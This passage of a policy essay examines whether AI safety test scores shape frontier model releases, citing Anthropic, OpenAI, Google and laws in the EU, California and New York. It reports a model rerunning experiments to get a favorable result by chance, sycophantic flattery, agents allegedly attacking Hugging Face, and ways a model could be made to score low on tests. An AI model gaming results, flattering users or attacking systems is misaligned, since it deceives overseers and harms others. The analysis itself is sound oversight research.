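So the evaluation mattered, although no fixed rule connected it to the decision. If Mythos Preview had not found those flaws, Anthropic would probably have sold it in the usual way. Anthropic could also have had other motives, since a restricted launch attracts publicity and pleases the large companies that get early access. But it gave up sales of its best model, and most published safety scores have led companies to give up less.

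The scores mattered much less to Anthropic's formal rulings on the same model. The system card reports the model's results on a set of AI research tasks but states that the company did not use those results to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold for automated research. That ruling rested mainly on the judgement of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who talked to employees and watched how they worked. The company considers the decision informed but admits that it is "inherently difficult to make its basis legible".

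Anthropic supports the judgement with examples. In one, a user who asked for a technical tutorial kept finding errors in it, even after twice asking the model to check its facts. In another, Mythos Preview ran about 160 further experiments, most of them on identical code, to try to get a favorable measurement by chance. These are the kind of specific facts Meehl wanted from anyone who overrules a formula, and outside researchers can judge how serious they are. But Anthropic chose the examples to illustrate a conclusion it had already reached, so they can't show how often the model fails in this way.

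Anthropic surveyed its staff again, and four of 18 gave the model an even chance of qualifying as an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its setup. The company suspected that a follow-up conversation would reduce the number, as it had for Opus 4.6, but did not hold one. The first answers were no more alarming for the stronger model than for Opus 4.6, which suggests that such small surveys are a poor way to track progress.

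One of the biology rulings depended on how Anthropic interpreted its own policy. The policy set a threshold for models that could "significantly help" capable groups make new kinds of biological weapons. Anthropic conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models had passed this threshold because they made such groups more productive in general. It ruled that Mythos Preview was below the threshold because it had intended the threshold to cover a much larger change, comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert. In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote the threshold to match the danger it had in mind.

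The narrower reading is probably better, since an ordinary search engine also saves a biologist time. Even so, Anthropic did not discover that its wording was too broad until a model met it. A guideline committee that raised the GRACE cut-off after seeing how many patients exceeded 140 might also have good reasons, but readers would want to see them before the new cut-off was applied to patients.

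Anthropic has since found a way to release models of this class. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company's November 2026 announcement, describes one model under two names. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in those fields must apply for Mythos 5.2. The danger found in testing now affects who gets which version more than whether Anthropic releases the model.

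Google appears to have done something similar. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst's commentary from Futurum Group, Google offers its Flash Cyber model only to defenders it has vetted. Futurum Group writes that all three companies reached this policy independently, but that is hard to know because Anthropic announced its restriction publicly in April and the others could have copied it. Too little is public about Google's tests of Flash Cyber to judge whether a score influenced the decision.

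### When the scores were good and the testers were uneasy

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had done well on its usual tests and that users in a small trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, so it had to weigh good results against the testers' impressions. It relied on the results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. It promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block future launches even when the test results looked good.

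Here the scores clearly decided the release, and the testers' overall judgment would have done better. But sycophancy is not a catastrophic danger, and the update did not involve a capability threshold. The case is also a poor basis for a general rule, since OpenAI investigated this launch because it failed. Testers may have been equally uneasy about other updates that turned out fine, and nobody would have had a reason to publish that. Dawes, Faust and Meehl found that experts who can overrule a formula do so too often. OpenAI could check whether its testers would do the same by recording their doubts before every launch.

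The failure also happened partly because no test measured sycophancy. User approval was a particularly bad substitute, because people tend to like being flattered. A sycophancy test could have turned the testers' impression into a score that executives would have found harder to dismiss. GPT-6.1 Astra may be an example of the effect of such a test, since OpenAI was measuring honesty by then and cancelled the model partly because of the result.

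### What insiders report

David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before leaving the company after three and a half years. Robinson published an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, which The News International summarises in *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Robinson argues that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. Robinson thinks new rules would not be enough and that companies would need a culture like that of nuclear power stations and busy airports, where backup systems stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

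Robinson could see better than any outside reviewer how test results reached decision-makers. But the essay, as reported, is about haste and culture, and does not describe a particular score that executives ignored. Someone who resigns in protest may also remember the worst launches more clearly than the others. OpenAI could respond by pointing to the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had confirmed five days earlier.

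Some details of the first Astra launch fit Robinson's complaint. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to explain which tests of Astra's behaviour it had built after training, and to add that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable. Later it corrected some health results because it had set up the tests wrongly. OpenAI deserves credit for these corrections, and they may not have affected the release decision. But readers needed the caveat about reliability on release day, when they were deciding whether to trust the model.

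Carroll and Williams raised their concerns about Astra in public while working at OpenAI, so someone at the company had probably noticed the bad monitoring results. The people who approved the release more likely knew about the results and judged that other evidence outweighed them. For a clinical score, that would be an override with a stated reason, though some of OpenAI's own specialists doubted the reason.

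Competition could explain why such a reason prevails. When asked why Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 despite Apollo's findings, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, said that the company needs to remain commercially relevant, that competition is fierce, and that there are hardly any minimum safety requirements beyond publishing a policy. Painter adds Anthropic's argument about less careful rivals, which the company used when it rewrote its policy. Both arguments give leaders a reason to interpret doubtful results generously, though neither is evidence that a particular score was ignored.

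### Models that nobody outside sees

Nearly all of these cases involve models that companies released or announced. The cases where a score had the largest effect may be missing, because a company that abandons a model after a bad result usually has no reason to mention it. Outsiders know about GPT-6.1 Astra because the *Wall Street Journal* reported the cancellation and OpenAI then confirmed it.

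Suppose a company trains 12 models. Three do badly on safety tests, so it quietly drops or retrains them and releases the other nine. An outsider would see only nine acceptable sets of scores and nine releases, and might conclude that the tests never stop a release, even though they stopped a quarter of the models. A chart audit that included only patients who had angiography would mislead in the same way, since it would leave out patients whose doctors decided against the procedure because of their scores.

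Much of the testing now happens at stages where a failure would be even less visible. OpenAI requires Astra models to pass behavioural tests before its own staff can use them widely. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour review before internal use of a model, Mythos Preview, and it disclosed the review after the model had passed. If an early version had failed and Anthropic had fixed the problem within a week, the public record might look the same.

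Missing cases can also make the tests look stronger than they are. A company has reason to publicise a decision to hold a model back, because it looks responsible, and to keep quiet about a release that went ahead over its testers' objections. If a company retrains a model and repeats a test until it passes, the published score may partly reflect luck or training aimed at the test. To correct for both problems, companies would have to register each model before testing it and report every outcome, including for models they abandoned, much as researchers register clinical trials in advance.

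## Laws and agreements: which require action on a score and which only a report

Companies made nearly all of the release decisions of 2025 and 2026 under policies they had written and could rewrite. Some of those policies now have legal force. A law can require a company to test its model, publish the results, justify its decision or act when a result is bad, but only a duty to act makes a release depend on the score. The table compares three sets of rules for developers of the most powerful models: the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act.

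| Must the company... | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| test the model? | Yes, with state-of-the-art methods | As its own framework provides | As its own framework provides |
| publish the results? | A summary where necessary, with full results going to the EU's AI Office | A summary, by the day of release | A summary, by the day of release |
| justify its decision? | Yes, to the AI Office | No | No |
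| act on a bad result? | Yes, by criteria it sets itself | Only if its own framework requires it | Only if its own framework requires it |
| In force | 2 August 2025 (duties under the AI Act) | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

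None of the three names a test, or a score at which a company must hold a model back.

### The European Code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes it as the default way to show compliance with the Act.

A company that signs the safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) promises to define measurable risk tiers for each main danger. The tiers work like capability thresholds, and at least one must lie above what the model can do now. The company compares its model with the tiers, adds a safety margin to allow for tests that don't bring out the model's full abilities and for other errors, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not,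 the company may not go on developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a measurable tier could look like. A model reaches the cyber tier when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. The company must then protect the model from theft by most attackers and check the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities. Much like the GRACE cut-off of 140, the tier links a measured result to specific actions.

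The Code requires only an "appropriate" safety margin, so two companies could draw opposite conclusions from the same result. If a model solved 8 of 20 such challenges, its true success rate could be from 22% to 61% (95% Wilson interval), so the company could not rule out that the model had reached the tier. The model would have to solve 5 or fewer for the whole range to fall below 50%.

Companies also choose their own tiers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that defining the tiers in advance stops companies from adjusting their tolerance for risk just before a release, but the Code may still allow late changes. It requires a company to approve its framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market, but allows later updates if the company records and explains them. The Code does not make clear whether the two-week limit covers updates. If it doesn't,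 a company could still change a requirement eight days before a launch, as Anthropic did before Claude Opus 4, although the AI Office would receive the new version within five business days.

The Code's most demanding requirements concern the company's reasons. In a Model Report to the AI Office, the company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. It must also describe how it decided to proceed, including whether outside testers influenced the decision. Stein-Perlman had asked companies for much of this. The company must also submit all the relevant test results, explain how it drew out the model's abilities, and provide at least five random samples of the model's work from each relevant test.

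Outsiders will see little of this, because the company has to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The report is due by the day of release, so a company could write the justification after deciding to release. But the AI Office can check later whether the conditions the company named have occurred, which a reader of a system card usually can't do.

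Regulators get their power from the Act, not the Code. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies under Article 101 and order them under Article 93 to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Neither American state law lets a regulator recall a model for being dangerous.

### California and New York

SB 53 requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The law, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists what the framework must cover, including thresholds, safeguards and how the company reviews its assessments when it decides to deploy a model. It does not set the thresholds or specify what should happen when a model crosses one.

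A company therefore breaks the law by continuing above a threshold if it promised to pause there, but not if it promised only to "consider" pausing. This gives companies a reason to promise less. They can also withdraw a promise, as long as they publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the $1 million penalty is small for a large company. It is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, which could be fined up to $600 million under the AI Act.

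Earlier proposals were stricter. California's governor vetoed one of them, SB 1047, in 2024, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). An August 2025 draft of SB 53 that Stanford Law School (2025) analysed had a section on independent audits, which the final law lacks. Legislators also cut the maximum fine from $10 million and made assessments of models in internal use confidential, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

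New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, which the state later weakened. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and also allowed courts to issue orders. Developers had to keep records of their tests detailed enough for others to repeat them.

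Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The complaint was partly fair, because the bill did not define an unreasonable risk by any test result, and a company could have learned what the ban covered only when a judge ruled that the company had violated it. But legislators could have fixed this by making the ban more specific instead of removing it.

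The final text, New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), mostly copies SB 53. A major difference, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), is that developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A large developer also may not operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers matters such as the company's owners and addresses. A company could lose permission to operate for failing to file the statement, but not for reporting an alarming score.

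Illinois has passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All of these state laws face federal pressure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

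### Enforcement in California

The first public accusation under SB 53 concerned a rating. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking SB 53 by failing to keep the safety commitments that came with the rating. The law can make a score matter because a High rating turns a company's promise about High models into a legal duty. The drawback is that the Midas Project would have had no such promise to cite if OpenAI had rated the model lower.

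California's largest action so far concerns the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the incident, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks narrowing it was a mistake. SB 53 requires a loss of control to be reported only if it kills or injures someone, or leads to a catastrophe with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. New York's original bill would probably have covered the attack, because it included cases in which a model gave evidence of increased danger by acting without a user's request.

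The California Attorney General sued OpenAI anyway on 16 November. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it to the company. It argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew what its models could do and tested them in a flawed environment with their safeguards removed.

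If the court accepts that argument, a high hacking score in a company's own test results could help show that it knew of the danger, even though no statute said how it had to respond. Doctors who record a high risk and do nothing may fear lawsuits for a similar reason. Such a ruling could make companies more careful after a bad result, or less willing to run the test. The lawsuit also seeks court orders, which could change how OpenAI tests its models in a way that a $1 million fine would not.

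### Washington's interventions

The federal government has intervened in releases more directly than any state, but has explained its actions less. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the main events. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

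The role of test scores in this is unclear. Early access would let the government run its own tests, but The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell which results would worry officials or how they would respond.

In Anthropic's case, the government may have been reacting to the models' hacking ability, which was the company's own reason for restricting Mythos Preview in April. But the models' abilities presumably did not fall between 12 June and 1 July, so if a score prompted the withdrawal, something else must explain the return, such as better safeguards, new limits on access or a change of mind. OpenAI itself rated GPT-5.6 High for cyberattacks, and the government may have relied on that rating, on its own tests or on neither. Outsiders can see what the government did, but not which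 score, if any, it was responding to. Auditors of clinical charts have the opposite problem, because they can see the score but not its effect.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) According to Reuters (2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know what standards the auditors will apply.

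Neither deadline depends on a test result. The auditors could still make scores matter more by checking whether each company did what its framework required after a bad result. If they check only that a company has a testing procedure and a safety team, the audits will become the kind of ritual Power described.

### Can an outside reviewer stop a release?

Reviewers have recently gained much better access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with the outside assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential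 information and ask them to delay publication.

Neither company announced that these reviewers could stop a release. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank examiner reports to a regulator that can punish the bank. METR can only publish what it finds or tell someone with more power. A critical METR report might still give the Attorney General grounds to investigate, since SB 53 forbids a large developer to make materially misleading statements about whether it followed its framework.

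Anthropic's oversight trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has a little more power. It can request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic chooses. Anthropic must also brief it regularly. A critical review would not by itself block a model. But Anthropic needs the Trust's approval when its argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks from competitors' models, and the Trust could withhold that approval.

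The EU Code limits companies' control over what some reviewers publish. Companies that sign it must give independent evaluators access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. But this access begins after release, so the findings are more likely to lead to a model's withdrawal than to prevent its launch.

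Reviewers who work inside a company may be most useful for finding out how it makes decisions. They could learn whether executives saw a worrying result before approving a release, and whether anyone changed the plan because of it.

### Should a bad score legally block a release?

A binding threshold would require a company to hold back a model, or add particular safeguards, once a test result passed a set level. Kentucky's judges and the doctors who used the Canadian neck rule changed their decisions when a score came with an instruction, though an instruction did not have this effect with the head rule. A company would find a legal threshold harder to reinterpret after an inconvenient result than its own policy. The threshold would also weaken the argument that a careful company must keep pace with less careful rivals, at least among companies the law covers.

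The more a threshold costs a company, the more the company gains from a low score, which it can get without falsifying anything. Suppose the law blocks models that solve at least half of a set of 20 tasks, and a model's true success rate is 60%. The model has about a 13% chance of scoring below half on one set. If the company tries five different sets and submits the lowest score, the chance rises to about 49%. The company could also give the model weaker tools or less time, or train it to do badly on the tested tasks. A regulator could reduce these problems by choosing the tasks in secret, requiring companies to report every run, and paying outsiders to draw out the model's full ability, but each measure would make the law more expensive to enforce.

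A legal threshold can also keep a poor test in use. English mental health staff kept using suicide risk ratings even after NICE advised against them, and a test written into a statute would be even harder to remove. SB 53 already has this problem with its definition of a frontier model, which covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that finds a more efficient way to train could build a dangerous model below that threshold. Under the law, a state department must recommend updates to the definition every year, but the legislature would still have to pass them.

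*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an evidence dilemma in which governments that act too early may entrench policies that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report favours SB 53's approach of first making companies disclose evidence and giving governments the means to verify it. That is a good way to improve later laws, but it offers little protection in the meantime if a company discloses a bad result and releases the model anyway.

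The objections are strongest against a law that names a particular test and pass mark, and weaker against one that lets companies replace their tests but fixes what must follow when a model crosses a threshold. The EU Code is close to the second kind, since companies set the tiers but may not proceed if they find the risk unacceptable. It would be stricter if a company could change its tiers only for models it had not yet tested. The company could still retire a saturated test, but it could not move the threshold after seeing the model's result.

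New York may eventually try something in between. The New York State Senate bill *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), introduced in May, would require the state's regulator to set minimum standards for companies' frameworks by July 2028. Standards for what a company must do after a bad result might still be current then, although standards that named today's tests would probably be out of date.
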